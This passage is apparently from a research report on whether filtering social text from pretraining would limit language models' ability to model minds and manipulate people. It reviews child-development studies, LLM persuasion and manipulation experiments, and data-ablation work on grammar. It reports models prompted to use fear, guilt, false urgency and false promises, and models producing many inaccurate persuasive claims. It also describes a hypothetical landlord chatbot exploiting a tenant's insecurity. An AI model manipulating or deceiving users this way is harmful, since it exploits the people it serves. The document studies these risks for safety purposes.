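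Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for theory-of-mind stories. They left out those that were also important for predicting ordinary text and replaced the rest with an average value. Changing at most a few parameters in every hundred thousand lowered the average score of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 62 to 49 percent, and that of a similar model, Qwen 2.5, from 67 to 43 percent. Changing parameters at random had no such effect.

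These parameters affect more than social reasoning. The altered models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them did worse on a broad exam of general knowledge. Many of the parameters help the model keep track of where words are in a text. In Jamba, which handles word position differently, the same procedure did not lower the theory-of-mind score. The size of the losses calls for some caution, because Wu and colleagues tried many settings and reported the most damaging one for each model.

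### What late learning means for a filter

Late learning has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for filtering. The text that teaches belief tracking may be rare, so a model must process an enormous amount of text to see enough of it. Filtering out some of it could then delay the ability, perhaps beyond the end of training. Or belief tracking may depend on more general skills, such as remembering where things are and who did what, which take a long time to learn from text of every kind. In that case, a filter for social text would leave most of what the model needs.

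The second explanation fits the studies somewhat better. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned the facts of a scene before it learned to track beliefs, and most of the mechanisms researchers have found in models are not specific to reasoning about minds. However, a model could have these general skills and still need many examples of people acting on mistaken beliefs before it learned to apply those skills to people. The order in which skills appear doesn't show which text produced them.

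Even if the first explanation is right, the filter would have to be very thorough. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters first did better than chance after roughly 300 to 500 billion tokens, out of nearly 4 trillion. Suppose that only text about people's beliefs contributes to the ability, and that a filter removes 90 percent of it. Over its full training, the filtered model would still process as much of this text as an unfiltered model does in its first 400 billion tokens, which is about when the unfiltered model's scores began to rise. If the developer doubled the amount of training text, the filter would have to catch 95 percent to leave the same amount behind. This estimate is rough because it is so uncertain when the scores began to rise, but it suggests that a filter can miss less text than the late start of learning seems to allow.

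A developer could also try to avoid belief tracking by training a smaller model or stopping training early. Based on the evidence from OLMo 2, either would work, but the resulting model would be much less useful.

Separating the two explanations would require changing the training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for models pretrained without the standard false-belief stories, which would show how much the scores depend on a familiar plot. A broader ablation that removed social text in general would be needed to test whether models can learn to track beliefs without it. Even that would answer the question only for reasoning about beliefs. None of these studies measured when a model learns to tell from a few lines that a writer is young, nervous or easily impressed, and a model could learn to do this much earlier than it learns to track beliefs.

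## How much manipulation depends on modeling minds

Keeping social text out of training would make a model less manipulative only if manipulation depends on understanding people. Some of it clearly does. Suppose a student writes to her landlord's chatbot about her boiler. The chatbot could tell her that tenants always pay for new boilers, which works because she doesn't know the law. It could also notice that she is new to the city and unsure of herself, and use that by mentioning that difficult tenants struggle to get references.

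Other tricks don't require such guesses. The chatbot could send her fifteen claims about the price of boilers, praise her for asking such a sensible question, or say that a discount ends tonight. A model can learn sales phrasing from marketing emails, and it can learn to flatter if raters reward flattery in post-training. Even the lie about the law would fool many people if the chatbot sent it to every tenant. A company that tries hundreds of messages and keeps the most profitable could end up with very manipulative messages without modeling any particular tenant.

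### Teaching three-year-olds about beliefs

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, ran the clearest experiment on whether understanding minds leads to deception. In their game, a child hides a candy under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed. The adult then asks where the candy is and looks under the cup the child points to. A child who tells the truth loses the candy. The researchers selected 42 children, aged about three, who told the truth in all ten rounds.

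The researchers randomly assigned the children to six sessions of either theory-of-mind training or unrelated tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one training exercise, in which a child learned that a pencil box did not contain pencils and had to say what someone else would expect to find in it. After the training, the trained children lied in about six out of ten rounds and the others in fewer than two, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted for more than a month.

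The training exercise didn't involve lying, so learning about beliefs probably caused the change. But the sample was small and the lie was very simple. Such a lie may not require a full grasp of false beliefs. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children lied more later if they understood early that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside. Their understanding of false beliefs did not predict later lying. If the same is true of language models, a filter could lower a model's false-belief scores without removing the understanding it needs to tell a simple lie.

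A model can also mislead someone without anything like a plan to deceive, because it sometimes produces false statements that sound likely. A three-year-old who says the candy is under the wrong cup, by contrast, is nearly always confused or lying.

### Persuasive children and manipulative adults

Persuasion is harder to study than lying because an argument can succeed for many reasons. Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013), in *I can talk you into it*, asked children aged three to eight to persuade a puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet refused up to three times, each time stating a belief that justified its refusal. Children who scored higher on false-belief tests made more arguments. This was a correlation, and a talkative child might do well at both tasks.

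Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022), in *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, tested understanding of beliefs and understanding of feelings separately. One test of understanding feelings asked how a bullied boy would try to look if he didn't want his classmates to see that he was sad. The 143 children also imagined a birthday party with one slice of cake left over and tried to talk a friend's mother into giving it to them. Only their understanding of feelings predicted how varied and how good their arguments were, and understanding beliefs about beliefs made no separate contribution. However, some of this connection comes from the scoring, which gave extra points for arguments about the other person or about feelings. The scoring also didn't measure whether the arguments would have persuaded anyone.

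Among adults, people with manipulative personalities do not seem to be unusually good at reading others. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a cynical, exploitative way of dealing with others, scored very slightly lower on understanding what others think and feel (a correlation of −0.09) and clearly lower on sharing those feelings (−0.29). The results for narcissism are less consistent. The meta-analysis found no reliable link with understanding others, while the review *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* reports a positive link in more than half of its studies.

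These figures are better evidence of who wants to manipulate than of who can. They come mostly from self-report questionnaires, and nobody measured whether the Machiavellian participants succeeded in manipulating anyone. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the people most eager to manipulate are the best at reading other people's minds. In adults, a lack of concern for others seems to matter more than that ability.

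### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviewed experiments on persuasion and deception by language models. Conversations with a model generally changed people's minds about as much as conversations with a human, or slightly more. But most of the experiments did not use fine-tuning, deception or rapport, any of which might have made the models more persuasive.

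The largest experiments so far did use fine-tuning. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

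Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three versions tested added more than one point. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. The other two trained models on such information along with details like age, gender and party. The small gains suggest that persuasion didn't depend heavily on knowing the listener.

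Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction: reframing an issue to fit the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which draws people out about their own experiences. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true to persuade. With the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims.

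Post-training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points for two open models, but less than one point on average for commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained heavily.

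Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information matters more than personalization, which is right for the kinds of personalization they tested but doesn't show that modeling the listener is useless. Even the "unpersonalized" models could read and respond to everything a participant wrote, so personalization could only add to what the conversation already revealed. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and part of that gain may have come from responding to the person. The system that picked replies was also predicting a listener's reaction, which is part of social modeling ability. It made the open models produce only about 1.2 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would account for less than 0.4 of the 2.3 points it added to persuasion. The comparison is rough, but the system had probably learned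 something about how people respond besides their preference for facts.

Other research has found tailoring more effective. A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The studies define personalization differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

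An ordinary conversation can't show whether a persuader won by understanding the listener or just by having good arguments. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to separate the two. A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect things the target may like or dislike, such as how fast AI develops. The target is missing four of the facts and starts out preferring C. Learning two of the missing facts would make it switch to A, but learning all four would make it choose B. The persuader can't lie, so it has to reveal those two facts and withhold the other two.

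In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask. The target is a simple program that answers such questions truthfully, never volunteers anything, and responds to nothing except relevant facts. A persuader who revealed *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, would succeed with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

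The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. A random persuader's best chance of success is 7.5 percent, which it gets by revealing six facts.

OpenAI's o1-preview persuaded the program in 78 percent of revealed games but did not reliably beat chance in hidden ones. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and then replaced the program with people. In one experiment the human targets acted on values the researchers assigned them, and in another they acted on their own. The table gives the percentage of games the persuader won.

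| Target | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 22 | 6 | 65 |
| Person with assigned values | 34 | 35 | 51 | 66 |
| Person with own values | 37 | 54 | 43 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 failed when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although it asked them very little. In hidden games with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions about the target's knowledge or values and revealed 4.4 facts. The researchers calculated that the program, given the same messages, would have chosen o3's proposal in 2 percent of those games, compared with 51 percent for the real people.

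Part of that gap comes from how ties were handled rather than from rhetoric. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People with assigned values never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made, and in 19 percent of games they got a better one. Much of this persuasion therefore did the target no harm.

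Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds. The evidence supports this, with some reservations. The program was an unnaturally unhelpful partner, and o3 may have failed because it is bad at planning over several steps, whether or not other minds are involved. The samples were small, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games. The researchers also dropped 55 percent of the games with assigned values and 65 percent of those with people's own values, mostly because the target hadn't started with the expected choice. Newer models may well do better in hidden games than o3, which dates from April 2025, since Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat people at giving story characters particular beliefs.

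The revealed games also show how much knowledge of the target can help. It raised o3's success against the program from 6 to 65 percent. With people's own values, success rose from 43 to 94 percent, though this difference is not statistically reliable if the dropped games are included. A model that could learn as much from a person's messages would have a real advantage, and people often volunteer what they know and want.

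### Tests of manipulation

Persuading someone with accurate facts is not manipulation, so the political experiments measure something slightly different. Jones and Bergen describe a study that is closer to measuring manipulation. Participants who relied on an "aggressive" version of a model made the wrong decision 56 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those with a helpful version, even though a right answer was worth $30. In other experiments, models passed as human in five-minute conversations with people who were trying to detect them. A model trained on human writing sounds human anyway, so passing may not require a good sense of what a suspicious person looks for.

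*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested manipulation directly on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favored one option. The others talked to one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both of which had a hidden goal of promoting an option. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, and the other was told not to deceive anyone or make things up.

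In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. But the two versions did not differ reliably in how often they changed people's views on policy, or in how often people then agreed to sign a petition or donate money. The first version did better on one measure for investments and one for supplements. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

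Most of these tactics could appear in a sales manual, so they belong to the first of the three targets, written knowledge about influencing people. The experiment suggests that using them more often adds little on average. It doesn't show that removing such writing from training would be harmless or useless, because both versions came from the same model, trained on the same text. Akbulut and colleagues also left some of the most worrying cases for later research, including personalized manipulation of vulnerable people and conversations about companionship and romance. Knowing a particular person's weaknesses should matter most in those cases.

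### The same ability in teaching and care

Social modeling ability also makes a model more useful. A chatbot that can tell the student is unsure of the law can explain in plain words who normally pays for a boiler, and suggest that she check her tenancy agreement before paying. One that can't may give an answer written for a lawyer, or fail to notice that she has misunderstood it. Moore and colleagues list recognizing users' intentions and being sensitive to their emotions among the uses of theory of mind, and note that people already use language models as teachers, therapists and companions.

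Studies of children suggest that kindness and deception draw on some of the same understanding of other minds. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* describes a meta-analysis of 76 studies, which found that children with a better theory of mind were more likely to help, share or comfort. Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues found that six-year-olds choose more varied examples when teaching another child a new idea than when learning it themselves, and that young children can also choose evidence to mislead someone.

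Tact sometimes means lying. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, worked with 66 children aged nine and ten who had not hidden their disappointment at a bad present. Some spent four sessions discussing what story characters thought and felt. Two weeks later, they were more likely than the others to tell a kind lie about a disappointing present, but the effect had faded after six months. Similar lessons in Ding's experiment had taught younger children to lie for candy, so how children used the lessons depended on what they wanted.

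Weakening a model's ability to understand people in order to prevent manipulation might harm teaching and care more than it hinders crude manipulation. A scammer can send the same lie to a million people and profit from the few who believe it, but a tutor who gives every pupil the same explanation doesn't help those who misunderstood it. The best objection is that personalized manipulation is the greater worry. A chatbot that spends months learning what frightens a lonely person could do far more harm than a mass email, and someone who gives enough weight to that danger might accept a worse tutor to reduce it.

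### Which of the three targets matters most

Inferring what a particular person is like probably matters most for the manipulation that is hardest to resist, because a manipulator has to find or guess a weakness before exploiting it. The results from the revealed games, Matz's tailored messages and the children's arguments over cake fit this view. The strongest evidence against it is that Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of only 0.43 points from personalization, but they measured political opinions, and facts such as a person's age or party are not weaknesses to exploit.

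Reasoning about what others believe matters second most. Deliberate deception requires some of it, and in two experiments children who had lessons about minds became more likely to lie, for candy in one and out of kindness in the other. But a simple lie requires very little of this reasoning, and o3 persuaded people well even though it failed to work out what a less helpful target knew and wanted. Written knowledge about influencing people, which is all that Skladany's ban would remove, seems to matter least. Well-known psychological techniques often persuaded people no better than presenting many facts.

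This ranking is uncertain. A safer claim is that a model with little of any of the three could still change many people's minds by producing many plausible claims. Even that goes slightly beyond the evidence, because every model in these experiments had learned from ordinary human text. A model trained without such text might be worse at choosing claims that people find plausible.

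## What models learn when direct examples are removed

A data ablation can show whether a model needs a certain kind of text to learn something. Researchers train one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without that kind of text, then compare the two. Linguists have trained hundreds of models this way to study grammar. Grammar suits the method because software can find most examples of a sentence pattern and a test needs only two sentences. These experiments show how much a model can learn from indirect evidence, the text that a filter would leave behind.

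### Removing one sentence pattern

One of these tests compares "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" with "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. The second is easy to mistake for the correct one because the plural "lights" is next to the verb.

In 2024 Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues turned ablation into a general method called filtered corpus training. For the test above, they removed every training sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights". The training text could still include "She bought a sketch of lights" and "The sketch doesn't appear", and a model might infer the missing combination from those. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) gives the full results.

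They built 15 such filters and trained 160 small models on Wikipedia text, with and without the filters. Half the models were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and half were LSTMs, an older design. Filtering lowered accuracy on the matching tests by an average of 4.6 points for the transformers and 5.4 for the LSTMs.

Accuracy fell much more on some patterns than these averages suggest. Without phrases like "of lights" in subjects, the LSTMs lost 23 points and the transformers 8. Without sentences like "Only students have ever complained about morning classes", the transformers lost 29 points and the LSTMs 7. Whether indirect evidence is enough therefore depends on the model's design as well as the text, and a filter that works on one design may fail on another. Accuracy can also hide part of a filter's effect, because the margin in favor of the correct sentence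 was usually smaller in the filtered models, even when they still got the answer right.

Several of the 15 filters were narrower than they sound. To test whether a model knows that "those" needs a plural noun, Patil and colleagues removed phrases with "those" and a plural noun only when the noun appeared in the test, so the model could still read thousands of others. If a social test used a story about a book in a box, a similar filter would remove stories about books in boxes but keep stories about a fork in a kitchen. Few people would expect that to stop a model from learning social modeling.

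Jumelet went further in an experiment on words like "any" and "ever". English speakers say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". "Any" fits roughly where a general statement implies more specific ones. For example, if Mary didn't eat cookies, she didn't eat chocolate cookies. Jumelet removed every sentence containing a word of this kind and trained new models on the rest. A simple classifier could still identify which sentences allowed such inferences from the models' internal activity, so the models had learned the concept without the words that depend on it most visibly. If beliefs are similar, removing the word "thinks" from the training text would not stop a model from representing what someone thinks.

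### A phrase the model had never seen

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tried to identify the indirect evidence that models learn from. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their training text had 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by early adolescence. Only 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances contained such a phrase.

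A model got a test item right only if it rated the correct phrase above all four of its corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full collection scored about 70 percent. After Misra and Mahowald removed all the examples they had found, new models still scored 47 percent.

A few examples may have slipped through, since the search had found 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. To see whether leftovers could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald planted 300 phrases with scrambled word order in the training text. The models learned almost nothing from them. Other models saw a scrambled order, "five beautiful a days", in place of every real example. Even they scored only 37 percent on it, less than models that had never seen the real phrase scored on the real phrase. Those models must have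 learned the real phrase from something else in the text.

Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models learned the unseen phrase from more common expressions that also treat a plural as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". When they removed these as well, the models gave the unseen phrase a probability about 36.5 percent lower on average. Removing a much larger amount of unrelated text lowered the probability less. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of words.

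The related expressions mattered much less when the model had seen the phrase itself. Direct and indirect evidence can therefore partly replace each other. A developer who removed text about outdated photographs but missed many stories about mistaken people might see little effect and wrongly conclude that the removed text had never mattered.

### Tracing the evidence sentence by sentence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to search for sources without guessing. They used the 15 patterns that Patil and colleagues had studied, the same Wikipedia text, and five transformers with 67 million parameters each.

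They began by measuring how strongly a trained model prefers each correct sentence. For every pair, they calculated

margin = log(probability of the correct sentence) − log(probability of the incorrect one).

They turned the margins into a loss, a number that falls as the preferences improve and that depends mostly on pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right. Then they estimated how much each of the 2.4 million training sentences contributed to the preferences, using a method called influence functions:

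influence of sentence *i* ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The list gᵢ gives the change in the model's loss on sentence *i* from a small change to each parameter, and q gives the same for the grammar pairs. The term H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the overall training loss curves around the trained model. A sentence gets a high score if adjusting the parameters to predict it better would also improve the model on the grammar pairs. Dai and colleagues approximated H because it is far too large to compute exactly, and rescaled the scores so that a few unusual sentences would not dominate.

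For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples and treated the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the collection, as indirect evidence. They removed these sentences, trained a new model from the same starting parameters, and tested it on pairs they had not used for the scoring. For comparison, they trained another model after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency instead.

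Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 patterns and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one pattern typically lowered accuracy on that pattern by 11.4 points and on any other pattern by only 0.3. This difference is encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove one ability and leave the rest intact.

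Most of the influential sentences contained no direct example. When Dai and colleagues ranked all the sentences together by influence, direct examples made up less than 19 percent of the top 60,000 for 14 of the patterns and 34 percent for the other. But a direct example does not necessarily have less influence than another sentence, as four of the patterns illustrate. The table gives direct examples as a percentage of each group of sentences.

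| What the test checks | Whole collection | Top 100 | Top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights", not "There aren't all lights" | 1.2 | 90.0 | 14.9 |
| The verb agrees with "sketch" in "a sketch of lights" | 18.3 | 71.0 | 34.1 |
| Which verbs can be passive | 4.3 | 29.4 | 12.7 |
| "Themselves" matches a subject that contains a relative clause | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Direct examples were far more common near the top of the list than in the collection as a whole. For ten of the patterns, the collection contains fewer than 60,000 direct examples altogether, too few to fill the list. A filter for direct examples would remove many of the most useful sentences but leave a very large number of weaker ones.

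The indirect sentences resembled the tests more in structure than in vocabulary. For a test about "themselves" after a long, complicated subject, one such sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a subject and the right pronoun, but no relative clause. A keyword search would have missed much of this evidence. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most words in common with the tests did less damage than removing those with the highest influence.

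The 12-point figure needs some caution because the largest losses mostly came from patterns that the models had barely learned, where a small disturbance could change many answers. Some of the "indirect" evidence was also quite direct, because Dai and colleagues used Patil's narrower filters. For a test about "this sketch", the indirect evidence included a sentence with "those products", which follows the same rule with a different noun.

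Even so, many models kept much of what they had learned. They averaged 78 percent across the patterns before any removal, so losing 11 or 12 points would still leave them well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues also never removed the direct and indirect evidence for a pattern together, which someone trying to keep an ability out of a model would want to do.

### Where generalization fails

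The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar and must therefore be born with some knowledge of them. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn four of these rules without direct examples of them. They trained models with and without those examples on 10 million to 50 million words of text like what children encounter, mostly transcribed speech. The table shows the transformers' accuracy after training on 50 million words.

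| Rule | Correct and incorrect sentence | Without direct examples | With direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" / "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Forming questions | "Will the man who did read the book leave?" / "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy said the girl likes herself" / "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 65.1 | 62.1 |
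| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" / "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 84.9 | 75.2 |

The transformers did better than chance on all four rules without direct examples, even when trained on only 10 million words. Restoring the examples did not consistently help, but this isn't strong evidence that they are useless, because they made up only about 0.2 percent of sentences for questions and 0.07 percent for reflexive pronouns. In most novels, characters act on mistaken beliefs in far more than one sentence in a thousand, so removing those passages could have a much larger effect.

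Indirect evidence was not always enough. Scores for questions stayed close to chance even after the models read 100 million words of this kind of text. On reflexive pronouns, models reached about 75 percent with 100 million words, while children reach about 90 percent by age six, though on different tests.

Others have found similar failures. Dai and colleagues note that Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) found only weak generalization in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* Yang and colleagues describe a stricter test in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn two of the island rules. They also describe a study in which larger models learned the island rules but missed the exceptions. Apparently, a model can learn a general pattern from related text and still get the details wrong. A model trained on text with social examples filtered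 out might likewise know that people sometimes make mistakes but lose track of who is mistaken about what.

These failures may not last as models grow, so they are weak evidence that a large model would fail. GPT-2, which has the same design as Yang's transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 percent on questions. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of the test. Neither model was trained with the direct examples removed, so their scores don't show whether more indirect evidence would have been enough.

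### Guessing who wrote the text

A model can also learn to infer what a writer is like from text that doesn't resemble the missing examples. Whatever the text is about, recognizing the writer helps the model predict the words, as it did with the student's question about her boiler.

Suppose two people wrote equal shares of a collection of gardening tips. Whenever either of them could write "while" or "whilst", the first chooses "whilst" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The cost of predicting a choice, in bits, is on average

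cost = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where *p* is the probability of "whilst". A model that ignores the writer sees "whilst" half the time, so *p* is 0.5 and each choice costs 1 bit, as much as a coin toss. A model that knows the writer pays only 0.47 bits.

A model can infer who is writing from the text itself. Suppose two writers contribute equally to a set of gardening tips, and the first chooses "whilst" over "while" 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. If a text has already used "whilst" once, the chance that it is by the first writer rises from 50 to 90 percent. The chance that the next choice is also "whilst" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the model's average loss on that choice falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits. That is more than half of the reduction it would get from knowing the writer for certain. Real writers differ less on most words, but they differ on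 a great many, and training favors every small improvement in prediction. A filter for psychology or mental-state talk would not remove these gardening tips.

This idea comes from Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Andreas imagines that each text begins with a person whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which the person then puts into words. The model is trained only on the words, but it can predict them better by inferring the beliefs and desires behind them. To continue an essay whose author thinks rutabagas are sentient, for example, a model has to estimate what else such a person would believe.

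Andreas trained a small model on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten simple statements. The statements were about things like cats and elephants, and none mentioned a mind. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second type believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. The articles did not name their authors, and the model was trained only to predict the text, but it still kept track of the type of author. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the model's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that activity to the average for the first type, 89 percent of the statements the model produced fitted that type.

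The same thing can happen with real writing. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit inside the model tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted positive or negative ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the model write favorable or unfavorable reviews. This is weaker evidence about filtering than the encyclopedia, because reviews are full of direct statements of feeling. But the model learned something about its writers while it was still making serious grammatical errors.

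Neither experiment shows that a model can recognize a nervous student. An author type in the encyclopedia was just a list of statements, and liking a product is a passing attitude rather than a trait. Andreas also gives an example of a larger model, GPT-3, contradicting what a story had said about its author. The author had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but GPT-3 continued the story by writing that she had always made it for them as a child.

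A model also learns only the traits that affect the words it reads. It could learn from gardening tips that people who write "whilst" also write "colour", but not that a person who apologizes before asking a question is likely to give in to pressure. To learn that, it would have to read exchanges in which such people respond to others. A filter might therefore have a better chance of hiding how people react than what they are like, and a manipulator needs to know both. However, the filter would have to remove a great deal of conversation.

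### Models raised on dialogue or stories

Some researchers train a model on a single kind of text instead of removing one kind. Many of them take part in BabyLM, an annual challenge to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter, usually 10 or 100 million words. If social ability came mainly from conversation or fiction, a model trained on either alone should have unusually strong social skills.

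Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained separate GPT-2 models of the same design on five sources, using about 29 million words from each. They tested the models on grammar and on how closely their scores for whether two words have similar meanings correlated with people's ratings.

| Training text | Grammar (%) | Word similarity (correlation) |
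|---|---|---|
| Conversations between young children and adults | 78.3 | 0.24 |
| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture of speech, books and encyclopedia text | 82.9 | 0.42 |

The model's grammar scores hardly depended on whether it had read family conversations or encyclopedia articles, but its scores on word meanings depended much more on the source. The mixture did best or tied for best on both. A second design, RoBERTa, gave a different ranking. It scored 79 percent on grammar after training on the GPT-4 conversations and 58 to 63 percent after training on any of the other texts. It is therefore risky to generalize from one model about what models learn from each kind of text.

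Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, similarly compared models trained on 10 million words of speech to children, classic books, simple AI-written stories, or a mixture. Models trained on classic books or the mixture had the best grammar at every size tested. On a test of basic world knowledge, in which the models judged which of two situations was more plausible, every model scored between 49.6 and 51.2 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the test could not distinguish between the sources.

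Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on short exchanges between children and caregivers. It did worse than comparable models on most of the standard tests but very well at choosing the right continuation of a dialogue. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies improved this skill. The dialogue test comes closest to measuring social ability, because a good reply has to suit what the other person just said. But a model could often choose correctly by matching topics, without any idea of what the speaker knows or wants.

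None of this work shows whether conversation or fiction teaches a model to reason about beliefs. Feng and colleagues recommend that future work add theory-of-mind tests, among other things, but these would probably reveal little with models this small. Models that can't tell a plausible situation from an implausible one are unlikely to follow a story about who saw the wine being moved. If every model scored 50 percent, we couldn't tell from the results which kind of text matters.

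### From grammar to social ability

Based on the grammar studies, it is fairly safe to predict that a social filter that removes direct examples will usually weaken an ability rather than prevent it. Small models trained on modest amounts of text could still learn much of what the missing examples would have taught, often from text that looked quite different. Phrases like "a few days" helped them learn "a beautiful five days", and text about outdated photographs, corrections and copied lists could similarly help a model learn about beliefs.

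It is harder to predict how much weaker the ability would become. Grammar may be unusually easy to recover because nearly every sentence contains some of the same building blocks. OLMo 2 learned to track beliefs much later than grammar and less reliably, so belief tracking has less margin for losing evidence. A developer would also remove a far larger share of the text than most of the grammar filters did. If belief tracking behaves more like question formation than like "a beautiful five days", an aggressive filter could keep a small or medium-sized model near chance.

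The largest models may be better at recovering what a filter removes. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the training text that influences larger models shares fewer words with the questions they answer. If so, these models learn from less obviously related text, and a filter would have to remove a wider range of text to prevent this.

The three targets probably also differ in how hard they are to remove. Written knowledge about influencing people includes specific findings, which a model can't learn from related text the way it can learn a rule of grammar. Reasoning about beliefs is more like grammar, because a model can piece together the general pattern from related cases. Inferring what a writer is like seems hardest to remove, because there is still some evidence for it as long as different people wrote the remaining text.

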